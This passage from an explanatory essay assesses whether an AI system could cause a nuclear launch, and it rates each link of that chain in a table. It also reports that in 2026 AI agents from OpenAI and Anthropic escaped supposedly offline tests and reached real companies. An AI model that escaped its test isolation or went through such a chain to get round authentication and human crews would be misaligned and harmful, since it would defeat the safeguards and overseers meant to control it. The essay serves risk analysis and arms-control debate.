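In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen beforehand. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave too little time to decide. The Soviet Union had built a related system in the 1980s, known as Perimeter or the "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even after an attack had killed its leaders. That system reportedly kept a few officers in the process.

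Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automation can also make a nuclear threat more credible, because people have less chance to back down. This makes a false alarm more dangerous, since a leader who doubts a warning can wait for more information, but an automated system would wait only if its designers had foreseen the doubt.

Current American plans for AI are more about handling information than launching missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Department of Defense strategy to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, using AI to help organise and analyse the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with this wider system. This is compatible with a promise that only a person can order a launch.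 But if that person has less than ten minutes to decide and relies on a model's summary, the model could strongly influence the decision without controlling the weapons.

### The chain, link by link

Public evidence supports some steps in the missile story much better than others. A step counts as "demonstrated" here if an AI system, or in one case ordinary software, has performed it outside a purely verbal exercise.

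| Link | Status | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat a modern cipher | Not demonstrated | Design: too many keys to try |
| Exploit a flaw in protective software | Demonstrated on civilian systems | The model's ability |
| Find or steal a key | Demonstrated on real organisations | Design: how well people guard keys |
| Notice that one system leads to another | Partly demonstrated | The model's ability |
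| Reach a separate military network | Not demonstrated | Design: no direct connection |
| Operate physical equipment | Partly demonstrated | Both |
| Issue a nuclear order that crews accept | Not demonstrated | Design: authentication |
| Get crews to act, or do without them | Not demonstrated | Design: human action required |
| Guide a missile to its target | Demonstrated by ordinary software for decades | Little: the missile does it |
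| Decide that a launch serves its goal | Partly demonstrated, only in games | The goal and role that people supply |

Noticing connections is rated only "partly" because the agents that linked Hugging Face to their test, and those that solved Zero Energy, worked on ordinary computer networks. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can do the same on an unfamiliar military network. Operating equipment is also rated "partly" because Cooling Tower was a simulation and a person approved the physical actions in Booz Allen's imitation factory.

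A better model would help most where ability is the barrier. It would help much less with authentication, since reasoning can't produce a random code the model has never seen. Retrying wouldn't help either, and a rejected order would probably alert the people it was meant to fool. So the sceptic's conclusion about nuclear launch is largely right, but mainly because of safeguards that would also stop a capable person with a clear purpose. An AI system's lack of context or purpose adds little to that protection.

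The lack of a demonstration doesn't show that such an attack is impossible, because no responsible tester would let a model attack a working nuclear command system, and governments would keep the results of any test on a copy secret. Supposedly isolated systems also failed in 2026, when both OpenAI's agents and Claude models reached real companies from tests that were meant to be offline. Nuclear networks receive far more care than AI companies' test environments, but those incidents are a reason to test whether a network is really separate instead of relying on its diagram.

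People can also remove a barrier themselves. If a military connected its launch network to a wider one, or let a model check whether orders were valid, some of the links marked "not demonstrated" would become easier for existing models.
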